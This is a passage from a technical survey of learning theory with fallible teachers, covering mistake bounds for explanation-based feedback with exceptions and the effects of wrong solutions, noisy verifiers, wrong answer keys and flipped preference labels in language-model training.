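Setting β = α²/m⁴ limits the error from missing features to α/2. The second stage adds at most α/4, even if every prediction in it is wrong. That leaves α/4 for the mistakes of the first stage, the excess error of the chosen rule, and bad luck in the third stage. For the teacher with a 5% exception rate and α = 1%, the overall mistake rate is at most 6%, made up of 5 percentage points for the exceptions, 0.5 for missed features, 0.25 for the second stage, and 0.25 for the other three sources combined.

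The number of examples required follows from this budget. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the discovery stage makes about 1/β = m⁴/α² mistakes. These must be at most a share α of the sequence, so

n ≈ m⁴/α³.

For the second stage, the relevant bound is the one for agnostic learning, in which the excess error is of order √(εd/n₂) + d/n₂ when the learner has n₂ labelled examples. The capacity d is of order m², since a list has up to m(m − 1) conditions to fill in. Keeping the excess below α takes about εm²/α² + m²/α examples. But the second stage may use only a share α of the sequence, so the whole sequence must be longer by a factor of 1/α:

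n ≈ εm²/α³ + m²/α².

With m = 10, α = 1% and the 5% teacher, discovery requires on the order of 10¹⁰ examples and the choice of a rule about 6 million. Almost the entire cost therefore comes from finding the features. Including the chance of failure, Sabato states the result as a mistake rate of at most ε + α, with probability at least 1 − δ, for sequences of length

(m⁴ + log(1/δ))/α³,

up to logarithmic factors.

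The exception rate sets the level to which the error falls, but it doesn't appear in the formula for this length. According to the formula, a teacher who is wrong 5% of the time requires no more examples than one who is wrong 0.1% of the time, because discovery takes so many examples that the extra ones for choosing a rule hardly matter. With a perfect teacher, the 2018 algorithm makes at most 100 mistakes for ten components, so its error rate is at most 1% over a sequence of only 10,000 examples.

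### How long is long enough?

The figure of 10¹⁰ leaves out constants and logarithms, which are large. With β at one in 100 million and δ at 5%, the theorem allows about 25 billion mistakes in the discovery stage. The sequence must contain about ten trillion examples for these mistakes to make up no more than 0.25% of it.

The simpler count of missed features would considerably reduce the number of examples needed. If the error from missing features is at most m√β, the learner can raise β to α²/(4m²), which is 25 times larger in the example. The number of examples then grows as m²/α³ instead of m⁴/α³, which is on the order of 10⁸ for ten components. With the constants and logarithms included, the sequence must still contain about 340 billion examples.

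| Algorithm | Bound after 10,000 examples | Bound in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| SR-DFF, published bound | 50.9% | 50% |
| SR-DFF, including the mistakes that create rules | 56% | 55% |
| One component per label | 31.8% | 30% |
| Feature discovery in three stages | None | 5% |

*Guaranteed mistake rates for the 5% teacher with ten components. The first three bounds are on the expected rate.*

A learner with a realistic number of examples would therefore have to rely on one of the first two algorithms, whose guarantees are far weaker. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how well those two would perform with an ordinary fallible teacher, or whether the three-stage algorithm needs close to trillions of examples in practice.

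Unlike StRoDFF, the three-stage algorithm doesn't need to know the exception rate or how many exceptions are similar, and its theorem doesn't require the exception rate to be below 25%. But it does need m, a target α and the length of the sequence. Sabato suggests that a series of guesses, like the one for SR-DFF, could remove some of these requirements.

### Which error falls to 5%

The guarantee limits observed error, not concept error. For the 5% teacher, an observed error of 6% in the third stage can mean a concept error of about 1.1% if the teacher's errors are random flips, or as much as 11% if they are concentrated on particular kinds of example. If the exceptions occur at random, regardless of the example, but an adversary follows a fixed plan to choose what the learner sees instead, the rule may be wrong on up to 6.3% of the genuine examples.

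The theorem covers all these cases because it lets the probability of an exception depend on the example. It does not distinguish between them, so a learner that reaches 6% error may have almost found the concept or may have learned many of the teacher's errors.

The discovery procedure can even help the learner learn the teacher's errors. If the teacher calls every bat a bird and explains that it "flies", that feature may appear often enough to stay on the list, and the learner may then use it to label every bat a bird.

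### When only the explanation is wrong

The exception rate also includes rounds in which only the explanation is wrong. Suppose the teacher mislabels 1% of examples and gives misleading explanations for another 4%. The exception rate is then 5%, so the theorem guarantees a mistake rate of 6%. But a learner who knew the concept would be wrong only 1% of the time, because a misleading explanation doesn't make a correct prediction count as a mistake.

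Whether the additional 4 points do real harm depends on how the bad explanations are distributed across the components. If they are spread evenly, every useful feature still appears in the records nearly as often as before. The second and third stages use only labels, so the learner's mistake rate should then approach 1%, the rate of wrong labels.

If the bad explanations all concern insects, which make up 4% of examples, the results may be much worse. The teacher might never mention six legs, leaving that feature off the list. The learner might then be unable to distinguish insects from other animals, even though every insect in its sample has the correct label. It could misclassify every insect and lose the full 4 percentage points of accuracy.

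The theorem shows that an error of ε + α is achievable, but not that every learner must make that many mistakes. The share of wrong labels is a lower bound on observed error when labels are flipped at random, but not when the wrong labels follow a pattern, as with the bats. The paper proves no lower bound for misleading explanations with correct labels.

### The missing fast algorithm

The three-stage algorithm is not efficient. Discovery is fast for each example, but in the second stage the learner must find the best list of rules. With ten components and β at one in 100 million, the proof allows for about 10⁷⁵⁷ possible lists. SR-DFF only has to compare each new example with the rules it already has.

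No fast method is likely to find the best list every time. Angluin and Laird's result on minimizing disagreements shows that the problem is hard even for a list with one set of conditions and a default answer, if the number of conditions can grow. But a learner might not need the best list. When the errors were random flips, Angluin and Laird avoided this search by testing conditions one at a time, and a teacher's explanations might allow a similar method when errors are less regular. The hardness results for agnostic learning don't rule this out, because they concern learners who receive no explanations.

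Sabato left open the problem of finding an efficient algorithm that brings the error down to the exception rate, and later work does not appear to have supplied one. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, presented in 2026, still treats SR-DFF's bound as the best known for components, and its results concern fixed sequences with a limited number of exceptions. Iverson and colleagues, also in 2026, studied how much a learner gains from making random choices and how much an adversary gains from reacting to them. For a teacher who explains and is wrong 5% of the time, the known efficient algorithms therefore still guarantee only an error of about the exception rate times the number of components, or six times the exception rate when every component has its own label.

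## What one exception can cost with any kind of teacher, 2025

The guarantees for a teacher who explains have so far assumed that the concept divides into components. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, October 2025) keeps the same rounds of prediction and correction but drops that assumption. It shows that a dimension d determines how many mistakes a learner must make when the teacher is never wrong. When the teacher is sometimes wrong, each exception adds at most d + 1 mistakes, and for some kinds of teacher no learner can do much better.

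A teacher in this framework consists of two functions. The first labels every example. The second takes a new example and the earlier one that the learner cited, and returns a feature. If the two examples have different labels, the feature must be true of the new one and false of the cited one. The feature need not separate whole groups of animals, and it may change with the cited example, even from one horse to another.

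A *teacher class* is the set of teachers the learner considers possible. Two teachers in the class may agree on every label but give different explanations. The learner starts with at least one labelled example so it has something to cite.

### A game the learner keeps losing

The dimension d is the length of the longest game in which an opponent can make the learner wrong in every round, whatever the learner answers. The opponent chooses the animals and the corrections, but at least one teacher in the class must fit all of them.

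Suppose an animal is dangerous if it has every feature on a secret list of one or two features. The learner starts with a harmless worm that has none of the features.

1. The opponent shows an animal with claws and fangs. The learner can cite only the worm, so it answers "harmless, like the worm". The correction is "dangerous, because it has claws".

2. The opponent shows an animal with claws but no fangs. If the learner answers "dangerous, like the first animal", the correction is "harmless, because it has no fangs", which fits the list "claws and fangs". If it answers "harmless, like the worm", the correction is "dangerous, because it has claws", which fits the list "claws".

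The learner is wrong twice either way. A tree can represent this game, with the opponent's moves as nodes and the learner's possible answers as branches. This tree has two levels of branches and no taller one exists, so the dimension is 2. A careful learner answers "harmless" until a correction reveals one item on the list. It then answers "dangerous" for every animal with that feature and cites the first dangerous animal, so its next mistake reveals the other item.

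Bar Oz and colleagues extend this to R lists of at most M features each, with a default label for animals that match no list. The dimension is at most RM, and in some cases exactly RM. Unlike components, these lists do not have to cover every animal, and there need not be a single feature that separates one list from another.

Littlestone introduced this kind of tree in 1988 for learning from labels alone. Its branches represent the possible correct labels, and the opponent always follows the one that contradicts the learner's prediction. With explanations, the correction can depend on the learner's whole answer, including the cited example, so the branches must represent that answer instead.

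### Why the dimension equals the best mistake bound

The opponent's strategy forces d mistakes on any learner that makes no random choices. To show that a learner can avoid making more than d, Bar Oz and colleagues adapt Littlestone's algorithm. Before each answer, the learner considers every label and example it could give and works out, for each correction that might follow, the dimension of the teachers that would still be possible. It then chooses the answer whose worst correction leaves the smallest dimension.

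Every mistake now lowers the dimension by at least one. If one did not, then for every answer the learner could have given, some correction would have left the dimension at d. The opponent could then show the current example, make that correction and win another d rounds, for a total of d + 1, which contradicts the definition of d. The learner can therefore make at most d mistakes. The theorem does not bound computing time, and these calculations may be impractical for a large teacher class.

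### From infinitely many mistakes to one

Suppose animals have infinitely many yes-or-no features and the concept is one of them, such as "has a backbone". The learner starts with an animal that has none of these features, labelled "no", and one that has them all, labelled "yes".

With labels alone, the opponent can show an animal that has every second feature among those still possible, then contradict the learner's prediction. Infinitely many features remain possible after each round, so the learner may be wrong forever. With 1,024 features, it would be wrong up to ten times, because each label can rule out half of the remaining features.

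With explanations, the learner answers "no, like the animal with no features" until the teacher corrects it. In this class, the teacher always explains that mistake by naming the feature that defines the concept, so the learner is never wrong again and the dimension is 1.

Explanations can also be worthless. A teacher might correct every mistake with "because it is this particular animal", which is true of the new example and false of all others but adds nothing to the label. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that adding such explanations to any label-only problem leaves the number of unavoidable mistakes unchanged.

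### Starting again after too many mistakes

The teacher may now make up to k exceptions. The learner runs the algorithm for a perfect teacher and counts its mistakes. When the count reaches d + 1, the learner discards everything it has learned and starts again.

The proof of the mistake bound is short. With correct feedback, the algorithm makes at most d mistakes, so any run with d + 1 mistakes must contain an exception. At most k runs can therefore end in a restart, and they account for at most k(d + 1) mistakes. The last run adds at most d. The total is at most

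k(d + 1) + d = (k + 1)d + k.

For d = 5 and k = 100, this is 605 mistakes. The learner needs to know d but not k. The method resembles the restarts that Angluin and colleagues used in the 1990s, except that their learner kept its counterexamples.

This argument hardly depends on explanations. It works for any form of feedback in which the learner can recognise its mistakes and can restart in the middle of a sequence without breaking the rules. Such a general method seems wasteful, since one wrong label can make the learner discard a great deal of correct feedback. But Bar Oz and colleagues prove that for some teacher classes of dimension at most d, every learner can be made to err at least

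(k + 1)d − k − 2

times on average. For d = 5 and k = 100, that is 403.

### A secret in four pieces

The proof uses a method from cryptography that Shamir published in 1979 for dividing a secret among several people. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Two points on the line determine that height, but a single point is compatible with any height. With a cubic curve, it takes four points. The method uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that every secret is still possible when only three points on the cubic are known.

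For d = 5, the teacher class works as follows.

- The concept can label a large block of examples in any way at all, so past labels give no clue to the next one. Each possible labelling has a code number.

- Every example in the block has its own cubic. If the example is truly positive, the secret in its cubic is the concept's code number. If it is truly negative, the secret is an arbitrary number.

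- When the learner wrongly answers "yes, like this one", the explanation gives a point on the cited example's cubic. The feature that the teacher names is true of only two examples, the new one and another whose position encodes the point. No other explanation helps to find the concept.

With a perfect teacher, the learner answers "no" until its first mistake gives it a positive example from the block. It then answers "yes" to everything new in the block and cites that example. After four more mistakes, five in total, it has four points on one cubic and can calculate the whole concept from them.

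This plan fails if exceptions are allowed. The opponent lets the learner collect four points by citing the same example, then counts that example's label as an exception. The example was actually negative, so its cubic contained an arbitrary number and the four points are useless. The earlier label was the only error, since all four corrections were right.

Citing several examples doesn't protect the learner, because the points it collects would lie on different cubics and it couldn't combine them. Answering "no" more often doesn't help either, because the opponent can still make the next label "yes". A learner that randomizes its answers is still wrong at least half the time, because in each round the opponent picks the label that the learner is less likely to give.

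The opponent can make the learner waste four mistakes in this way for each of 100 exceptions. The learner then needs four more mistakes with a correctly labelled example, for a total of 404. The published bound is 403, to allow for a randomised learner that gets lucky.

The theorem requires a sequence of at least 4(k + 1)d examples, which is 2,020 here. One hundred exceptions in 2,020 examples is almost exactly the 5% teacher's rate. A student who knew the concept would be wrong at most 100 times, or about 5% of the time. The best learner for this class is wrong at least 20% of the time on average, and the restart algorithm at most 30%.

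### How much cheaper an exception is with labels alone

In learning from labels alone, the height of Littlestone's tree is the *Littlestone dimension*. It gives the best mistake bound for a learner that makes no random choices when every label is right. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, determined what happens when up to k labels are wrong. If d is the Littlestone dimension, the best possible expected number of mistakes is k plus a term of order

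√(kd) + d.

For d = 5 and k = 100, that term is about 27, ignoring constants. The teacher who explains could force at least 303 mistakes beyond the 100 exceptions.

The algorithm gives every rule a budget of k mistakes and reduces that budget by one whenever the rule disagrees with a label. A wrong label therefore takes only one unit from the intended rule's budget, and the learner keeps what it has learned about the other rules, so it never has to start again. To make a prediction, the learner considers how many more mistakes the rules with budget left could cause it to make after each possible label.

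This learner has to make random choices. If the class contains only "always yes" and "always no", an opponent who can foresee each prediction can make the learner wrong 201 times in a row, although one of the two rules is wrong only k = 100 times. Filmus and colleagues give an exact formula for a learner that hides its random choices, which gives about 105.7 mistakes for the same k. For larger classes, a learner without random choices makes about 2k mistakes, plus terms that matter less as k grows.

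### Regret that does not vanish

*Regret* is the number of mistakes a learner makes beyond those of the best rule in the class. If the teacher errs at a fixed rate ε, then k is about εn after n examples. The regret per example with labels alone is then of order

√(εd/n) + d/n,

which has the same form as the agnostic bound for independent draws, with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension. It shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. With the 5% teacher, d = 5 and n = 10,000, it is about 0.55 percentage points, again ignoring constants.

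The secret-sharing class makes this impossible when d is 3 or more. Over 4(k + 1)d examples, the opponent can force a regret of at least (k + 1)(d − 2). For d = 5, this bound is 15% of the examples, and a longer sequence with proportionally more exceptions doesn't lower the percentage.

The difference arises because a label counts for or against every rule at once, whatever the learner predicted, while an explanation depends on the example the learner cited. One mislabelled example can therefore lead the learner to collect several useless explanations. The learner can't rely on labels alone either, because the blocks in the construction can be as large as the opponent likes and the concept may label them in any way, which makes the Littlestone dimension infinite.

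If a problem is manageable from labels alone, a learner may do better by ignoring the explanations. With 1,024 features, one of which is the concept, and k exceptions, the restart algorithm makes at most 2k + 1 mistakes. A learner that uses only labels makes at most k mistakes plus a term of order √(10k) + 10. The explanations save up to nine mistakes when the teacher is perfect, but with enough exceptions the label-only guarantee is better.

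### Equal dimensions, unequal costs

Exceptions do not always add as many mistakes as they do in the secret-sharing class. Any label-only problem becomes an explanation problem of the same dimension once the teacher adds uninformative explanations. The learner can ignore these explanations, so in a long sequence each exception adds little more than one mistake.

The component model lies between these extremes. With m components, d is of order m², because Dasgupta and Sabato's lower bound for a perfect teacher matches the 2018 upper bound. Sabato's bound for SR-DFF is m(m − 1) + mk, so each exception adds at most about m mistakes, which is of order √d.

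| Problem | Additional mistakes per exception | If d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret-sharing class | Between d − 1 and d + 1 | 99 to 101 |
| Components | At most of order √d | At most of order 10 |
| Labels with worthless explanations | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

*Average cost of an exception when there are many of them.*

The dimension therefore determines how hard a problem is to learn from a perfect teacher, but not how much harder the teacher's mistakes make it. Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which other property of the problem determines this added difficulty.

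Two papers from early 2026 report similar difficulties with questions that have several correct answers. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a class of dimension 1 for which regret always grows in proportion to the length of the sequence if the learner does not find out whether its own answer was acceptable. If the learner sees the full set of correct answers, regret for the same class stays constant. A learner that at least finds out when it was wrong can make its regret per round shrink towards zero whenever the relevant dimension and the number of possible answers are finite.

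*Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) proves that when a learner sees only part of the set of correct answers, noise can make every learner fail even if the class contains only two rules. It calls for a complexity measure that accounts for the amount of noise. The work on explanations lacks a similar measure.

### An opponent who reacts

The lower bound of 403 assumes an opponent who adapts to the learner. The opponent fixes each label and the possible explanations before the learner answers, but can base them on every earlier answer. Adapting matters because the exceptions must fall on the examples that the learner cites repeatedly, and an opponent who chose the exceptions in advance would have to guess which examples those would be.

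With labels alone, the ability to react does not change the order of the best mistake bound, but Iverson and colleagues proved in 2026 that it can make a significant difference with explanations. They also showed that for some classes, a randomised learner has a mistake bound that does not depend on d, even with exceptions, so d is a reliable guide only for deterministic learners. Their algorithm adds candidate concepts gradually instead of starting with all of them.

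The order of the examples also matters. Rules of the form "heavier than w kilograms" have VC dimension 1, so a few independent draws are enough to learn them well. But their Littlestone dimension, which applies when an opponent chooses the examples, is infinite, because the opponent can always show an animal whose weight lies between the heaviest "no" and the lightest "yes" and then contradict the learner's prediction. A set of rules with a large Littlestone dimension can therefore still be easy to learn from independent draws.

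Bar Oz and colleagues don't prove a matching lower bound for independent draws, and their construction probably wouldn't give one. Suppose positive and negative examples are equally common and each round has a 5% chance of being an exception, regardless of the example. The learner picks an example labelled "yes" and cites it until it has four points. That example's label and the four corrections are all correct with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the concept it calculates fails on later examples, the learner can try again with another example. Once it finds the right concept, its observed error falls to about 5%, compared with at least 20% against the opponent who reacts.

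## Wrong labels, reasoning and rewards in language-model training, 2023 to 2026

Language models learn from several kinds of feedback that can be wrong. Developers first train them to predict the next *token* (a word or part of one) in large amounts of text. They then train them further on worked solutions, people's choices between two responses, and the results of automatic checkers. A worked solution resembles an explanation in discriminative feature feedback, but it comes with every example, not only after a mistake, and it shows all the steps to the answer instead of one feature.

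### What correct steps are worth

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models a solution as one rule applied T times. Each time, the rule reads the problem and everything written so far, then adds one token. The last token is the answer. The teacher follows a rule from a known class and makes no errors, and only the learner's answers count in the test.

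If the class has VC dimension d, a learner who sees only problems and answers needs at most on the order of dT/α examples, up to logarithmic factors. For some classes, the factor dT is unavoidable. A learner who also sees the steps needs only about d·log T/α. With d = 10 and solutions of T = 1,000 tokens, dT is 10,000 and d·log T is about 70.

The steps help because each solution contains T examples of the same rule. A sample of m solutions shows the rule's output after mT beginnings, and the rules in a class of dimension d can produce at most about (mT)^d different patterns of outputs on these. The required sample size depends on the logarithm of that number, which grows only with log T. If the rule could change from one step to the next, as in a model that Malach proposed in 2023, the required sample size would grow in proportion to T.

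For a finite class of N rules, this analysis gives the same sample size with or without the steps, about ln(N/δ)/α. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, obtained a better bound by measuring how much the steps reveal. Suppose every rule that gets more than 1% of answers wrong also produces a solution different from the teacher's on at least 40% of problems. One worked solution then shows that such a rule is wrong with probability at least 40%, whereas an answer alone might do so only 1% of the time.

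Formally, take each rule whose answer error exceeds α and find the probability that its steps and answer both match the teacher's. Let I be the smallest value of −ln(this probability) among these rules. The proof for error-free labels then gives

n = ln(N/δ)/I.

With a million rules, a 1% error and 95% confidence, the number of examples falls from about 1,700 to 33, because −ln(0.6) is 0.51. Correct steps cannot increase the number of examples needed, because I is never smaller than α, but they don't reduce it if they have nothing to do with the answer.

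Research in 2026 focused on the remaining dependence on T. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that an earlier result had removed it but introduced a larger factor for the richness of the class. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) also assumes a teacher whose steps are all correct, and counts a solution as wrong if any token is wrong.

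### When some steps contradict the concept

If one wrong token spoils a solution, longer solutions have a higher exception rate. With a 5% chance of an error at each of twenty steps, only 36% of solutions are entirely right.

Altabaa and colleagues also analyse the agnostic case, in which the learner picks the rule that fails to reproduce the fewest solutions. Let J be the smallest excess solution error among rules whose answers are worse than the best rule's by at least α. The number of examples needed is then of order

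(d + ln(1/δ))/J²,

where d now measures the richness of the class when a rule must match whole solutions.

Random slips reduce J without making it zero. Suppose again that any rule with noticeably worse answers produces a different solution to at least 40% of problems, and that a slip doesn't affect later steps. On those problems, the intended rule matches the teacher's solution 36% of the time. A rival matches it at most 2% of the time, when a slip happens to produce the rival's solution. Across all problems, the intended rule's match rate is higher by at least 14 percentage points instead of 40, and the bound on the number of examples grows almost ninefold.

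Systematic errors can remove the guarantee altogether. Altabaa and colleagues describe a teacher whose answers fit some rule perfectly but whose steps fit no rule, perhaps because the teacher always leaves out a line that every rule would write. Every rule then fails on every solution, so J is zero and the learner has no reason to prefer one rule to another. A learner who used only the answers would still have the usual guarantee.

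Language-model training raises the probability of each token separately instead of comparing whole solutions in this way. A twenty-step solution with one wrong step therefore still gives useful feedback on the other nineteen, and the theorem may overstate the error of real models.

### Training on corrupted solutions

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on about 6,900 solutions from GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They first sorted the model's own mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation, forgetting a step or introducing an unexplained number. A program then inserted one type of mistake into the first or last equation of a solution and carried the wrong value through to the answer.

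They increased the share of corrupted solutions from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and counted a test problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. With correct solutions, the model solved 43.61% of the problems. When every solution was corrupted, it solved an average of 13.80% across all types of corruption, and almost none in the worst case.

Correct steps with a wrong final answer did the most damage, possibly because they teach the model to write a different number from the one it just calculated. Wrong steps with the right answer did the least damage. An error in the first equation did more damage than one in the last.

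The evidence on whether random errors are milder than patterned ones is weak. Errors of the "numbers from nowhere" type, which the program drew at random, reduced accuracy more slowly than the other error types. That fits the theory, since a model can learn to multiply where it should divide but cannot learn to predict a random number. However, the calculation errors were also random in size, and they did not have this milder effect.

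Misra and colleagues then trained each model further by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the answer is right. Accuracy rose to about 60% at every corruption rate, on average within half a percentage point of the model first trained on correct solutions. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone reached only 35%.

Even eight three-line examples of false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised that 35% to 69.30%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the worked solutions mainly teach the model how to lay out its reasoning. But eight examples of true sums led to only 60.93%, so chance may account for some of these differences. The rewards were also based on correct answers to all 7,473 training problems. The experiment therefore shows, for one small model and one set of problems, that a reliable second teacher can repair the damage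 done by the first.

Other studies that seem to disagree about wrong solutions make different comparisons. *Shape of Thought* (2025) compares solutions written by a stronger model with solutions written by people. The model's solutions can be better training material even when they all end in wrong answers. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) compares reasoning that led to wrong answers with reasoning that led to right ones, and LLaMA 3.1 8B did significantly worse after training only on the wrong set. Both results can hold if a strong model's failed solutions still contain many good steps, in a style that another model learns easily.

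*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) isolates the effect of wrong reasoning steps by keeping every final answer correct. On one question-answering task, models trained on incorrect steps gave the most accurate answers, and on two others they did about as well as models trained on correct steps. But their own reasoning steps were less accurate, which a test of final answers alone would not detect.

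### Checkers that accept wrong answers and reject right ones

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then raises the probability of the solutions that score above the group's average. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects.

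*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of checkers rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. A rule-based checker may reject 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. Language models acting as judges have accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened by announcing a step-by-step solution.

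In one mathematics dataset, more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were right. This differs from the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that a checker rejects. For example, if a checker accepted 500 answers, all right, and rejected another 500, of which 190 (38%) were right, its false-negative rate would be 190 out of 690, or 28%.

Suppose that chance alone decides which verdicts are wrong, with false-positive rate p and false-negative rate q. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − q, and a wrong answer earns p. The gap between them is

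(1 − q) − p = 1 − p − q,

compared with 1 for a perfect checker. If both rates equal ε, this is the factor 1 − 2ε familiar from random label flips.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Average reward, right answer | Average reward, wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 45% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
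| 60% | 45% | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

If wrong answers are rewarded with probability p and right answers are denied a reward with probability q, a model that is right with probability a earns an average reward of p + (1 − p − q)·a. As long as p + q is below 1, a more accurate model earns more, so random errors weaken the signal without changing the goal. If p + q exceeds 1, training favours wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) takes its title from the question of whether noisy rewards only slow a model's progress or also change where it ends up.

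### Correcting the rewards

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The *backward correction* replaces each reward r with (r − p)/(1 − p − q). For p = 10% and q = 20%, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Right answers then earn exactly 1 on average, and wrong answers 0.

The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate, q. It gives accepted answers a weight of q and rejected answers a weight of q − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely and, on average, leaves right ones alone. The correction also avoids dividing by 1 − p − q, which would magnify chance variation when the checker is poor.

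Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual training algorithm in these experiments, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This would cancel the backward correction, which only shifts and stretches the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in place of the normalised ones.

With the 10% and 20% rates, both corrections did nearly as well as training with a perfect checker. A harder test used a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. Across six sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right 20.3% of the time before training and 17.6% after training without a correction. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. The gap was positive for both formats, at 0.75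 and 0.35, so a positive gap does not ensure that training without a correction helps.

The improvement was smaller with a real checker. Cai and colleagues had a language model recheck some of the rejected answers to estimate the false-negative rate, and then applied the forward correction. This raised the average from 31.6% to 33.7% for the same model, and from 41.1% to 43.1% for a larger one. When a language model judged every answer instead, the two averages fell to 27.0% and 29.6%.

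### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong reference answer causes systematic errors. The checker rejects every right answer to that problem and accepts only answers that repeat the mistake. For that problem q is 100%, so the gap is −p, and training favours the wrong answer whenever the model produces it. A checker whose key has 5% wrong answers looks fairly reliable when averaged over all problems, but the model can learn a different response to each problem, including the wrong answers in the key.

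Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong answers with language models and by hand. They found that at least 16% were right, in some cases because a problem had several valid answers and the key listed only one.

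They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, than after training on right answers, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on competition problems. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required box worked about as well as training it on the wrong answers. As the share of wrong answers rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5% to 9.8%.

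The model itself produced these wrong answers, so they followed its usual mistakes. Training with random whole numbers as the answer key left the model 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before. Under the theory, random errors have no advantage here because no right answers remain to outweigh them.

Human errors had similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five large models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

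In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the reference answers for 2,048 problems with the model's own most common wrong answers. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most results stayed close to those obtained with correct answers. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the answers were wrong, but Llama models did worse when 50% or more were wrong.

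At low rates, the two studies hardly conflict, because a loss of 1.5% can count as "close". At high rates, their findings can both be true because they use different baselines. Rahman and colleagues report that the Qwen models kept their gains over the untrained model, whereas Zhu and Kang measure how far a model falls short of one trained on a correct key.

The number of right answers left in the key also differs. With 70% of the answers wrong, about 614 of the 2,048 problems still had the right one. In a separate experiment with a correct key, Rahman and colleagues raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by about 30 points with just eight problems. The model may therefore tolerate 70% wrong answers because it needs so few right ones. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model could solve at least once in sixteen attempts, so the right answers always had a chance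 of earning a reward.

The studies also disagree about corrections. Zhu and Kang trained on an answer key that was 50% wrong and gave the forward correction the true error rate, but it did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. Four other modified algorithms did no better, and all five stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below training on a correct key. Cai and colleagues had spread the errors over many responses, even in their harder test, whereas a wrong answer in the key rewards the same mistake every time. The learner cannot work out from a single error rate which problems have wrong answers in the key.

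### Flipped preferences

For tasks without a checkable answer, annotators compare two responses and choose the better one. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the other. It treats every choice as correct, so a reversed choice trains the model to favour the worse response.

If each choice has the same probability ε of being reversed, the learner can correct the loss, which is the score that training tries to minimise. Let L be the loss for the choice as recorded and L′ the loss for the opposite choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

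((1 − ε)L − εL′)/(1 − 2ε).

Let A be the loss for the true choice and B the loss for its opposite. The formula gives ((1 − ε)A − εB)/(1 − 2ε) with probability 1 − ε and ((1 − ε)B − εA)/(1 − 2ε) with probability ε. The B terms cancel in the average, leaving A, the loss for the true choice. At a 5% flip rate, the recorded choice gets a weight of 1.056 and the opposite choice a weight of −0.056.

Even without a correction, moderate rates of random flips can do little harm. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared a DPO-trained model with PaLM 2-L, a Google model, on a planning task. The trained model won 83.0% of comparisons with 10% of the labels flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%. A variant that uses the strength of each preference, instead of only which answer was preferred, won 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more.

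*CompassDPO* (2026) reports larger problems on a dataset about safe responses. Plain DPO was highly sensitive to flipped labels. The corrected loss slowed the decline, but performance still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates. The paper attributes this to the correction working on average over all the data, while a few flipped labels can dominate the small batch used in each training step. It proposes a competing method, which did best in the paper's own tests.

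Another approach is to find the flipped labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give less weight to choices that look unreliable. The fine-tuned model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. It was also higher than plain DPO's win rate on the original labels, perhaps because those labels already contained errors.

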